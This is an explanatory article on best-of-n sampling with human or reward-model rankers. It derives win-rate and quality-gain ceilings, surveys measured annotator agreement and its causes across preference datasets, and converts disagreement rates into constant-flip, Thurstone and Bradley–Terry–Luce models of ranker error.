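# Best-of-n sampling with noisy human rankers: how annotator disagreement limits the gain

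## What is best-of-n sampling, and what is the most it can gain?

Best-of-n sampling is a way to get better outputs from a generative model, such as a language model, without changing the model. The model generates n outputs for the same prompt, and a ranker picks the best one. The ranker can be a person, a panel of people, or a reward model, which is a program trained on people's choices to score outputs. The benefit comes entirely from the ranker's choice, so picking at random would give the same average quality as generating a single output, while requiring n times as many outputs.

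Suppose an editor wants a short summary of a news article. A language model's output is partly random, so four runs on the same request give four different summaries. Perhaps one misses the main point, two are passable and one is good. The editor reads all four and keeps the one she prefers. This is best-of-4 sampling, with the editor as ranker. She gains only if her favourite is better than what a single run would have given her, and a colleague might well have kept a different one. To judge how much such disagreement reduces the gain, we first need to know what a ranker who never errs would gain.

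### The procedure and its uses

The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt and a base model, the model that will write the outputs.
2. Draw n outputs independently, so that no attempt depends on the others.
3. Have the ranker name the best, breaking any tie at random.
4. Return that output and discard the others.

Most of the difficulty is in step 3. A reward model scores every output, and the one with the highest score is chosen. People more often give pairwise preferences, which means they look at two outputs and say which is better. The editor can find a winner this way by comparing the first two summaries, then comparing the better one with the third, and so on. This takes n − 1 comparisons, or three for four summaries. The method finds the best summary only if every comparison involving that summary is right.

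One use is to choose an answer for a user. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) drew 4, 16 or 64 answers from a question-answering model that could browse the web, and returned the one that a reward model ranked highest. They also called the method rejection sampling, a name still in use. In OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the ranker can be the user. OpenAI's documentation page *Command line options* lists a setting, labelled "best-of-N", for one to four attempts at a task. OpenAI invited users to "pick the best approach" in the launch announcement, which is quoted in the forum post *Codex generates multiple responses simultaneously*.

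The other main use is to choose training examples. Developers sample several outputs per prompt, keep the best and fine-tune a model on what they kept. *BrowserAgent* (2025), which applies the technique to programs that operate a web browser, describes it as widely adopted. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Llama 2 as an example and cites several later attempts to train a model to imitate its own best-of-n outputs directly. A ranking mistake in the first use gives one user a worse answer, but here it goes into the training data, and if the ranker makes the same mistake often, the new model learns to produce the kind of output the ranker wrongly prefers.

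Theoretical work often starts by treating the ranker as an oracle whose answers are true. This is nearly accurate when the task is to write code that passes a set of tests, because a computer can run the tests. A summary can't be checked this way. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, observe that most real settings are like the summary, and that "ground truth" there amounts to how often some oracular source, either human labellers or a strong language model, prefers one output to another. They add that if nobody ever observes anything except pairwise choices, it isn't clear that a true numerical score exists. The first set of ceilings below needs only a true order of the outputs, but the second set needs numerical scores.

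### Win rate and its ceilings

The usual measure of success is the win rate. Take the output that the ranker selected, set it beside a comparison output for the same prompt, and ask which is better:

win rate = P(selected output is better) + ½ · P(the two are equally good)

A base model wins 50% of the time against itself, so a 50% win rate means no gain. The true win rate is how often a model's output is actually better than the base model's, while a measured win rate is how often a judge says it is. The judge, like the ranker, can be wrong. The discussion below is about the true win rate with a perfect ranker.

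The maximum gain depends on where the comparison output comes from. Beirami and colleagues prove that the win rate cannot exceed n/(n+1) against a fresh output of the base model, one that was not among the n. The ranker's n outputs and this opponent all come from the same model in the same way, so each of the n + 1 is equally likely to be the best. The opponent is therefore the best with probability 1/(n+1). In every other case the best output is among the ranker's n, and a perfect ranker picks it and wins. With four summaries, the editor can beat a fifth, unseen summary at most 80% of the time.

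Percentiles give the same figure. Each output the base model might write for a prompt has a position on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). An output at 0.7 beats a fresh output 70% of the time, so the win rate is the average position of the outputs the ranker selects. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on the scale, so it averages 0.5. The highest of n draws averages n/(n+1). This result doesn't depend on how much better one output is than another.

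Ties and repeated outputs lower the win rate. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that produces one good output and one bad output with equal probability. The win rate never exceeds 75%, however many samples are drawn, because half of the fresh samples used for comparison are also the good output, and those comparisons are ties. In general, the shortfall at very large n approaches half the probability that the base model gives its single best output. This matters a great deal for a prompt such as "What is the capital of France?" but very little for a paragraph-long summary. If no single output has a probability above one in a thousand, the shortfall at n = 64 is at most about three percentage points.

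The comparison output can also be drawn at random from the same n outputs, including the selected one. With probability 1/n it is the selected output, which counts as a tie and earns half a win. Otherwise a perfect ranker's choice wins. The win rate is therefore (n − 1)/n + 1/(2n), or 1 − 1/(2n). Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) give this ceiling in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, where they used best-of-n to measure how well a model could tell good summaries from bad ones. They note that when people choose, best-of-2 would score exactly 75% if labellers never marked ties. That comparison used people's own rankings as the truth, so the human ranker was perfect by definition.

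| n | Ceiling against a fresh output, n/(n+1) | Ceiling against a random member of the same n, 1 − 1/(2n) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 96.9% |
| 64 | 98.5% | 99.2% |

The second column of ceilings is higher because the opponent comes from a batch that the selected output has already beaten. If one paper reports 75% for best-of-2 and another reports 67%, the first ranker looks better, but both may be perfect, with the whole difference coming from the choice of opponent. A true win rate of 75% for best-of-2 against fresh outputs is impossible. The choice matters at two or four samples, which is about as many as a busy person will read, but matters little at n = 64, where the conventions differ by less than a point. A third convention compares the selected output only with the ones the ranker rejected. A perfect ranker then scores 100% at any n,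 so the score doesn't measure how much the extra samples helped.

Many evaluations use an outside opponent instead, such as a human writer or a stronger model, and then there is no general ceiling. More samples won't help if the base model can never match the opponent, but if it sometimes surpasses the opponent, best-of-n with enough samples and a perfect ranker will win nearly every time. Measured results also vary with the opponent. Human judges preferred answers from WebGPT's largest model with best-of-64 to those of the people who demonstrated the task 56% of the time, to the top-voted answers on Reddit 69%, and to answers from the same model without best-of-n 68%.

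Only the last of these results can be compared with the table, and it is thirty points below the 98.5% ceiling. A perfect ranker would reach 68% with little more than two samples, whereas Nakano and colleagues drew sixty-four. Some of the gap must come from the reward model's mistakes and some from the judges', since errors in judging pull a measured win rate towards 50%. We can't tell from the win rate alone how much each contributes.

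### The gain in quality

Win rate measures how often the selected output is better, not how much better it is. It also changes little near the top of its scale. Going from 64 samples to 128 raises the maximum win rate against a fresh output only from 98.5% to 99.2%, although the selected outputs may still be improving noticeably.

To measure the gain, we have to assume that each output has a true quality that can be expressed as a number, and that these numbers follow some distribution. The standard assumption is that quality is normally distributed (a bell curve) across the base model's outputs for a prompt. If we measure quality in standard deviations from the average, the expected gain from a perfect ranker is m_n, the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. Except for very small n, m_n has no simple formula, but we can compute it by numerical integration. The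 web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the values up to n = 200.

| n | m_n | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | – |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.34 |
| 32 | 2.07 | 0.30 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| 128 | 2.59 | 0.25 |

If the editor's summaries average 60 on a hundred-point scale, with a standard deviation of 10, always choosing the best of four gives her an average of about 70. Choosing the best of 16 raises that to about 78, and the best of 100, where m_n is 2.51, to about 85. The standard deviation matters as much as n. If the base model writes nearly the same summary every time, the candidates differ little in quality, and a gain of one standard deviation may be too small for any reader to notice.

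Each doubling of n gains less than the one before and requires twice as many additional summaries. Going from one summary to two gains over half a standard deviation, while going from 64 to 128 gains only a quarter of a standard deviation. Four samples give about two fifths of the gain from a hundred. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes this as a tradeoff between reward and compute, and a human ranker also needs time to read the summaries.

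*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) includes a proof that, when quality is normally distributed, no method of selecting from n outputs can gain more than m_n on average, and that m_n is never more than √(2 log n), where log is the natural logarithm. The formula √(2 log n) is close to m_n only when n is very large. At n = 4 it gives 1.67, while m_n is 1.03, so it is a poor guide to the gain from choosing among a handful of drafts. It does show how slowly the maximum gain grows as n increases. Doubling the gain from four samples takes 32 samples, and doubling it again takes over 30,000.

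Unlike the win rate, the average advantage is m_n whether the opponent is a random member of the batch or a fresh output, because both have the same average quality. This value assumes that quality is normally distributed, which will be wrong for some tasks. When answers are simply right or wrong, no answer can be better than correct. A model that answers correctly 30% of the time has at least one correct answer among four attempts 76% of the time and among sixteen almost always, so beyond that there is almost nothing more to gain. For summaries, essays and other work that can be a little better or a little worse, the normal curve is a reasonable starting point, but the values for large n depend on its far tail, which is the least trustworthy part.

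All of these figures are for an editor who never picks the wrong summary. Real annotators often disagree about which of two outputs is better. In the summarisation work of Saunders and colleagues, they agreed on only about three comparisons in four. When two people disagree about a pair that has a true order, one of them is wrong. The remaining questions are how much of the 80% and the 1.03 standard deviations is left for four samples when the ranker makes errors, and whether the larger gains at 64 or 100 samples remain at all.

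## How often do human rankers disagree, and why?

When two annotators each pick the better of the same two model outputs, they disagree roughly a quarter of the time. The rate drops to a fifth or less when one output is plainly better, and rises above a third when the outputs are very similar or when annotators have to weigh several qualities in one judgment.

### Measured agreement

The agreement rate, a, is the share of pairs on which two independently chosen annotators prefer the same output, and the disagreement rate is 1 − a. Most published values come from projects that collected training data for reward models. The oldest comes from *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019), in which labellers picked the best of four outputs instead of the better of two. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), trained freelancers compared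 two summaries of the same Reddit post, and the researchers judged some of the same pairs. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) measured agreement on answers to general requests, both among labellers who had passed a screening test and among a second group who had not taken it.

In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers compared chatbot answers, giving either one overall preference or separate judgments of helpfulness and safety. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) recruited 33 graduate students to compare 720 pairs of chatbot replies from a dataset that Anthropic had released, and two students gave new judgments on each pair.

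| Work | What people judged | Who judged | Agreement | Ties | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | Best of four Reddit summaries | Researcher and labeller | 38% | One pick required | 25% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 72% | Left out | 50% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries from one model | Labeller and researcher | 77% | Left out | 50% |
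| Stiennon and colleagues | Two summaries from one model | Two researchers | 73% | Left out | 50% |
| Saunders and colleagues | Two summaries on a set topic | Two labellers | about 75% | Allowed | 50% without ties |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to general requests | Two screened labellers | 72.6% | Not given with the rate | 50% without ties |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Answers to general requests | Two unscreened labellers | 77.3% | Not given with the rate | 50% without ties |
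| *Safe RLHF* | Chatbot answers, overall | Two crowdworkers | 61.7% | Not given with the rate | 50% without ties |
| *Safe RLHF* | Chatbot answers, helpfulness only | Two crowdworkers | 69.0% | Not given with the rate | 50% without ties |
| *Safe RLHF* | Chatbot answers, safety only | Two crowdworkers | 66.5% | Not given with the rate | 50% without ties |
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot replies | Two students | 59% | "No preference" is a third answer | 36% |
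| Dsouza and Kovatchev | Chatbot replies | Two students | 81% | "No preference" agrees with anything | 68% |

The last two rows describe the same judgements, and from them we can calculate an agreement rate comparable to the one for summaries. The students chose opposite replies on 19% of pairs, and on another 22% exactly one of them had no preference. Since a fifth of all their answers were "no preference", both students must have given that answer on about 9% of pairs. They chose the same reply on the remaining 50%. When both chose a reply, they therefore agreed about 72% of the time (50 out of 69), which is what Stiennon and colleagues found for summaries five years earlier.

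A disagreement rate of "a fifth of comparisons" is therefore right for the Anthropic replies only if every pair on which someone had no preference counts as agreement. It is close for Ouyang and colleagues' unscreened labellers and for the labellers and researchers who compared summaries from one model, at 23% each. It is too low for most of the other pairwise rows. People who have to name a winner typically disagree 25% to 28% of the time, and the crowdworkers who gave a single overall verdict in *Safe RLHF* disagreed 38% of the time.

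Some datasets come with a different statistic, the share of response pairs on which any of several annotators disagreed. This share grows with the number of annotators, so it overstates how often two of them disagree. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found such disputes on 39% of pairs in MultiPref, where four people judged each pair, and on 24% in HelpSteer2, where three to five did. These figures leave out disputes in which nobody felt strongly. When four people split three to one, half of the possible pairings of annotators disagree, and when they split two and two, two-thirds do. If nobody marked a tie, MultiPref's 39% would mean that two randomly chosen annotators disagree 20% to 26% of the time. This estimate is rough, because ties would lower it and the omitted mild disputes would raise it.

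### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Chance-corrected measures subtract such matches. The best known is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (a − c) / (1 − c)

Here c is the agreement rate expected if both people answered independently, each giving each answer as often as they usually do. Kappa is 0 when they agree at rate c and 1 when they always agree. In a forced choice between two outputs shown in random order, c is 50% and κ is 2a − 1, so an agreement rate a of 72% gives a κ of 0.44.

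The correction matters most when c is not a half. Treating "no preference" as agreement raises the students' raw agreement from 59% to 81%, but also raises chance agreement from 36% to 68%, so kappa barely changes (from 0.36 to 0.40). Chance agreement would be even higher if the stronger model's answer always came first and annotators picked it 90% of the time. Two annotators would then agree on 82% of pairs even if neither had read the answers.

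The 38% agreement on the best of four summaries is above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is still poor, with a kappa of 0.17. The editor has to pick the best of four, which is a stricter test than a single comparison because two people can agree about most of the order and still put different summaries first. The labellers of 2019 may also have been worse than later ones.

In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, one of the largest recent datasets, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report a much higher kappa of 0.890 across some 40,000 pairs, ranging from 0.857 for prompts in languages other than English to 0.897 for code. Over 6,400 annotators took part, many of them specialists. The high figure does not show that good recruitment nearly eliminated disagreement, because it is a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences in the strength of a preference far more than small ones. If one person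 finds the first answer slightly better and another finds the second slightly better, they disagree about the winner, but this lowers the weighted kappa only slightly.

Filtering affects measured agreement even more. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier project from the same company, NVIDIA, reports kappa at each stage of processing. Three to five people judged each pair on a scale from −3 (first answer much better) to 3 (second much better), with no option for a tie. The raw kappa was 0.489. The team then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if those three lay more than two points apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping the pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it to 0.878.

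The 2025 dataset went through the first two of these steps before anyone computed its kappa. This filtering makes sense for training data, where a developer can do without the contested examples. A person choosing among n outputs can't skip the pairs that people find hard, so the raw 0.489 is the better guide to agreement in best-of-n sampling.

### What people disagree about

Zhang and colleagues read samples of the disputed pairs in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and sorted them by the apparent cause of the disagreement. A pair could fall under several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

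| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Style: length | 38% | 44% |
| Style: format | 20% | 32% |
| Style: aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Style: level of complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals: complying against refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals: one refusal against another | 20% | 0% |
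| Errors in the outputs | 14% | 24% |

An underspecified task allows two sensible readings. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one reply the model described itself as the server, and in the other it imitated a command prompt and waited for input. Differences in length are the most common cause of disagreement. For a question about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, annotators had to choose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. How often annotators disagree about refusals depends on the prompts, and MultiPref includes some written to provoke harmful answers. The last row refers to the model's mistakes, which one annotator may miss or forgive and another may not.

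Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that most disagreement reflects individual preferences and that annotator error plays a smaller part. Their best evidence is that on 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs, one annotator found the first output significantly better and another found the second significantly better. Annotators who shared an opinion and made random errors would rarely disagree so strongly. The taxonomy is weaker evidence. Almost any two answers differ in length, so a reader looking for a legitimate reason for a disagreement will often find one, even when an annotator was just careless.

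*How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?* (Yeh, Tao and colleagues, 2024) reports a study in which three annotators judged 160 pairs from the Anthropic dataset and explained each verdict. The researchers attributed 37% of the cases without consensus to different thresholds (such as how good an answer must be to count as helpful), 29% to different criteria, 28% to questions with no objective answer (such as requests for travel tips) and 2% to mislabelling. The share for thresholds is probably higher than it would be in a forced choice, because annotators could also answer "both are good" or "both are bad", so two people who ranked the answers identically could still give different verdicts.

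Yeh and colleagues also ran eight reward models over the whole dataset and found that all eight contradicted the original human label on 7% of pairs. Mislabelling explained 64% of those pairs on which the new annotators sided with the reward models. Mistakes therefore rarely explain why a panel splits, but they usually explain a label that contradicts both the reward models and the new annotators.

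Instructions account for some of the variation between projects. When Bai and colleagues built the Anthropic dataset, they mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). When *Safe RLHF* asked annotators about the two qualities separately, agreement rose by five to seven points, presumably because annotators no longer had to weigh one against the other.

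Rankers disagree even when the criteria are clear. Stiennon and colleagues wrote detailed guidelines, gave their labellers feedback and dismissed the weakest, but labellers still disagreed with each other on 28% of pairs. The researchers who had written the guidelines agreed no more often. Their agreement reached about 95% only on pairs they had discussed with each other. Some of their disagreements must have arisen because one of them had overlooked something, although colleagues also have social reasons to give way.

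How the question is asked may also affect agreement. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) asked 15 art experts to judge 150 Chinese paintings, once by scoring them from 1 to 5 and once by comparing pairs. The experts' rankings agreed more when they came from comparisons, with a Kendall's W (0 for unrelated rankings, 1 for identical ones) of 0.795, against 0.697 for scores. Comparisons still produced more agreement when the researchers equalised the number of judgements. Dsouza and Kovatchev ran a similar experiment with their students and found almost no difference, with kappas of 0.40 for choices and 0.38 for ratings. It is unclear whether the two results differ because of the expertise or the material.

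### Close pairs

Rankers also disagree more when the two outputs are more alike. In Stiennon and colleagues' study, the researchers agreed on about 80% of the easiest comparisons, which were between a model's summary and one written by a person. They agreed on about 65% of the hardest, which were between two summaries sampled at high temperature from the same model after reinforcement learning.

In best-of-n, all n candidates come from one model and answer one prompt, but many preference datasets pair outputs from different models. HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, used 17 models and always paired answers from different ones. Agreement rates from such data probably overstate how often rankers would agree when choosing among one model's outputs. The best available guide is the summary data, where agreement on pairs from a single model ranged from about 65% to 77%.

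To see how much closeness matters by itself, we need a task with a known right answer. *Preference-Guided Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation via Prompt Disagreement* (Jang, Kim and Yoon, 2026) uses image segmentation, in which a model marks which pixels of a picture belong to which object. Its results concern images, not language. Twenty people each saw 30 pairs of candidate markings and chose the more accurate one in each pair. The researchers measured accuracy as overlap with a correct marking (the shared area divided by the combined area) and sorted the pairs by the difference in accuracy between the two candidates.

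| Difficulty | Gap in overlap | Judgements | People chose the more accurate marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.18 or more | 200 | 96.7% |
| Medium | 0.04 to 0.18 | 200 | 95.3% |
| Hard | under 0.04 | 200 | 84.0% |

Rankers rarely make errors until the candidates are nearly equal, when the error rate more than triples. These rates measure error against a true answer rather than disagreement between two people, and converting one into the other requires a model of the ranker. Choosing the worse marking in a hard pair also does little harm, since the two are almost equally good.

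People did better on these hard segmentation pairs than two annotators usually do on text, even though they took only nine seconds per judgement on average. The segmentation task has a single criterion and a visible object to check against, both of which essays lack. Two essays can also differ greatly in style and be equally good overall. MultiPref and HelpSteer2 contain pairs like this, on which annotators strongly preferred opposite responses, and no measure of closeness in quality would have flagged those pairs as difficult. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators consistently preferred one of two answers in 45.5% of the cases where both had received the same helpfulness score.

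### Does the same person choose the same way twice?

Two rankers may disagree because their preferences differ or because one of them made a mistake. Comparing their choices can't separate these causes, but asking one ranker the same question twice can. A ranker who prefers short summaries will pick the short one again next week, while one who picked it because he was tired and misread a sentence may not.

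Survey researchers have long known that people's answers can be unstable. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a 1964 study by the political scientist Philip Converse, in which people questioned months apart gave almost random answers on several political issues. They looked for the same instability in AI training data using PRISM, where people score chatbot replies from 0 to 100, and PluriHarms, where people score the harmfulness of prompts on the same scale. More widely used datasets rarely show the same person the same output twice.

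PRISM contains 683 cases in which the same annotator scored two nearly identical exchanges, and the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. For the median annotator the share was 56%, so the pooled figure is presumably lower because a few consistent people supplied many of the cases. In 44 of the inconsistent cases, the exchanges were exactly the same. One person scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 reflected no real opinion and that 14 reflected an opinion formed on the spot. These 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, so we can't use them to estimate how often people give the same score twice.

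In PluriHarms, annotators rated some pairs of prompts that meant the same thing but were worded differently. An annotator's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of 281 comparisons. In other pairs, the researchers considered one prompt more harmful, but annotators rated the other as more harmful by more than 15 points in 8% of 392 comparisons. These results come from only seven pairs of prompts in total.

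Ghafouri and colleagues found the inconsistencies even among annotators who had passed attention checks, so inattention may not fully explain them. Inconsistent annotators also rated prompts about 13 points less harmful than consistent ones did, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that the noise is directional. The gap could also arise because annotators who score almost everything near 100 have little room to be inconsistent.

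A person's scores can shift without changing their choice, since someone in a generous mood may add 30 points to both candidates and still prefer the same one. Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment comes closer to what a ranker does, because each student judged the same pairs at different times, once by rating the replies and once by choosing between them directly. The students' ratings favored the opposite reply from their own direct choice in 12% of cases, compared with 19% when two different students made direct choices. If the ratings produced ties about as often as the direct choices did, a student who took a side both times took the same side about 82% of the time, against 72% for two different students. The change of format must have caused some of the reversals, so people asked the identical question twice would probably agree with themselves more than 82% of the time. Even so, much of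 the apparent disagreement between people also occurs within one person.

The pairs the students disagreed about most also changed between formats, with only about a quarter the same in both. The extent of two students' disagreement about a pair in one format correlated only weakly with its extent in the other (0.2). If fixed tastes had caused most of the disagreement, the same two students should have disagreed about the same pairs each time. But the measure is noisy with only two judges per pair, so stable taste could still account for a substantial share of the disagreement.

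## How is a disagreement rate turned into a model of a noisy ranker?

A model of a noisy ranker gives the chance that the ranker picks the worse of two outputs. To build one, we assume how errors arise and then set how often they occur so that two simulated rankers disagree as often as two real ones do. The resulting error rate depends on the assumption. When annotators agree on 80% of pairs, the average chance of misjudging a pair is 11% if we assume all pairs are equally hard, but 14% if we assume pairs closer in quality are harder.

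### From disagreement to error

Two annotators who agree about a pair may both be wrong, so a disagreement rate is not an error rate. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) points out that we can observe how often two annotators agree, but not how often either matches the truth.

The simplest bridge between the two is the constant-flip model. Each judgement contradicts the true order with the same probability ε, whatever the pair, and one person's errors are independent of another's. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

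a = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Solving for the error rate gives ε = (1 − √(2a − 1)) / 2. Agreement of 80% means an error rate of about 11.3%, 75% means 14.6%, and 63% means 24.5%. At high agreement, the error rate is only a little more than half the disagreement rate, because each disagreement contains exactly one mistake, which either rater could have made. Lehner (2015), in *Estimating the Accuracy of Automated Classification Systems Using Only Expert Ratings*, also infers raters' accuracy from their agreement.

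A ranker who never errs would agree with one of these annotators 88.7% of the time, which is more often than two annotators agree with each other. *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance* (Richie, Grover and Tsui, 2022) shows in simulations that a machine can score higher than the agreement rate between annotators, especially when the annotators are noisy. People often treat that rate as the highest score a machine could reach.

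Flipping labels at a constant rate is convenient for experiments. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) describes a test of reward models in which the researchers swapped the chosen and rejected responses in a random share of the training pairs. Such tests add noise to already noisy labels. If 11.3% of the labels were already wrong, swapping 30% of them at random leaves about 35% wrong.

### The Thurstone model

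If the flip probability is constant, the editor is as likely to prefer a dreadful summary to a superb one as she is to misrank two of nearly equal quality. This is hard to believe and does not fit the image-marking experiment of Jang and colleagues, where errors were concentrated on close pairs. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares uniform flips with flips that are more likely on close pairs, and calls the second kind more realistic. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) trains a neural network to estimate the flip probability from the content of each pair.

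The oldest model with this property comes from Thurstone's 1927 paper *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. Thurstone noted that an observer who compares the same two specimens of handwriting on different occasions does not always prefer the same one. He supposed that each specimen makes an impression that fluctuates around a typical value, and that the observer picks whichever makes the stronger impression at the time. In the simplest version, Case V, every specimen's impression fluctuates by the same amount.

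In best-of-n, a judge sees each output's quality plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. If the true gap between two outputs is d, the judge chooses the worse one with probability Φ(−d / (σ√2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The √2 appears because both assessments are noisy.

To find σ from an agreement rate, we assume that quality is also normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1, and draw pairs of outputs at random.

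1. Two judges' scores for the same output share its quality but not their noise, so their correlation, the reliability, is ρ = 1 / (1 + σ²).
2. Each judge perceives a gap between the two outputs in a pair. The two judges' perceived gaps also have correlation ρ, because subtracting one output from the other doubles the variance of the quality and of the noise alike.
3. The judges agree when their perceived gaps have the same sign. By a result that statisticians call Sheppard's theorem, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010), in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, trace back to Stieltjes, the chance that both gaps are positive is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π).
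4. The chance that both are negative is the same, so the two together give the agreement rate.

a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

Solving for ρ gives ρ = sin(π(a − 1/2)), with the angle in radians. Agreement of 80% gives a ρ of about 0.81 and a σ of 0.49. If the quality of the editor's summaries has a standard deviation of 10 points, her impression of each one is typically off by about 5 points.

The same formula gives a single judge's accuracy when ρ is replaced by √ρ, the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality. Here √ρ is 0.90, so one judge is right about 85.6% of the time, compared with 88.7% under constant flips.

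The relation can also be written in terms of Kendall's tau, a measure of how well two rankings match. Tau is the share of pairs that the rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, or 2a − 1. *Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) gives the conversion τ = (2/π) arcsin(ρ) and credits it to Greiner in 1909. For forced choices in random order, 2a − 1 is also Cohen's kappa, so the same formula converts a published kappa of 0.44 to a reliability of 0.64.

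Thurstone defined his scale so that one observer's impressions would be normally distributed on it. Extending the model to a group requires assuming that the group's impressions are normally distributed too. Thurstone thought this safe unless prejudices for or against particular features had "split" the group "in some curious way". Zhang and colleagues' annotators may be such a group, since some strongly preferred the answer that others strongly rejected.

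The other caution is that the formula expresses σ relative to the spread in quality of the outputs people compared. If the pairs in a dataset came from several models, and their quality varied 1.5 times as much as that of a single base model's outputs, the same judges would have a σ of 0.73 on the base model's scale. They would agree on about 73% of the base model's pairs, compared with 80% of the pairs in the dataset.

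### The Bradley–Terry–Luce model

Most reward models rest on a slightly different formula. In the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, a ranker chooses output 1 over output 2 with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q₁ − q₂)/λ))

where q₁ and q₂ are the qualities and λ is the noise scale. A λ near zero describes a perfect ranker, and a very large λ describes one who guesses. Many papers write β for 1/λ, so their scale runs the other way. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), for example, simulates annotators who are purely random at β = 0 and perfect as β approaches infinity.

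The model extends to any number of outputs. The chance of choosing an output is its exp(q/λ) divided by the sum of exp(q/λ) over all n outputs. Suppose the editor's four summaries are worth 45, 60, 62 and 72 points, and λ is 4 points. She picks the best one 88% of the time, one of the two passable ones nearly 12% of the time, and the 45-point one, which misses the main point, about 0.1% of the time.

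To fit λ to an agreement rate, consider two annotators who each choose the first output with probability p. They disagree if one picks the first and the other the second, which has probability 2p(1 − p). Averaged over random pairs, this must equal the disagreement rate, so

E[p(1 − p)] = (1 − a)/2

where E stands for the average. No simple formula gives λ, but a computer can try values until the two sides match. With normally distributed quality and 80% agreement, λ is about 0.40 standard deviations.

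| Agreement rate | Constant-flip error rate | Thurstone ρ | Thurstone σ | Thurstone average error | λ | Bradley–Terry–Luce average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11.3% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 14.4% | 0.40 | 14.2% |
| 75% | 14.6% | 0.71 | 0.64 | 18.2% | 0.53 | 18.0% |
| 72% | 16.8% | 0.64 | 0.75 | 20.6% | 0.62 | 20.3% |
| 63% | 24.5% | 0.40 | 1.23 | 28.3% | 1.04 | 28.1% |

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry–Luce columns nearly match because the two models differ only in the shape of the noise, a finding by psychologists that Yellott (1977) recounts in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. If each output's noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the high side) instead of a normal one, Thurstone's procedure yields exactly the Bradley–Terry–Luce probabilities. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from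 Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) treats both models as members of a larger family, in which the difference between the two outputs' noise can have almost any distribution.

Yellott proved that pairwise choices are not enough to identify the noise behind the Bradley–Terry–Luce formula, because distributions other than the Gumbel produce the same pairwise probabilities. If the formula must also hold for choices among three options, only the Gumbel fits. He also showed that, among models of Thurstone's type, only the one with Gumbel noise always keeps the choice probabilities the same when every option is duplicated an equal number of times. For example, someone offered a cup of coffee, a cup of tea and a glass of milk should be as likely to take coffee as someone offered ten identical servings of each.

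The models differ more clearly when we look at one gap at a time. Here all three have been fitted to 80% agreement:

| True gap, in standard deviations | Constant flip | Thurstone | Bradley–Terry–Luce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.3% | 44.2% | 43.7% |
| 0.5 | 11.3% | 23.3% | 22.0% |
| 1 | 11.3% | 7.3% | 7.4% |
| 2 | 11.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 11.3% | under 0.001% | 0.05% |

Half of all random pairs have a gap below about 0.95, and in that range the two graded models give similar error rates. At a gap of 2, a Bradley–Terry–Luce ranker errs more than three times as often as a Thurstone ranker, though both err rarely. The constant-flip ranker makes far fewer mistakes than either on close pairs and far more on easy ones.

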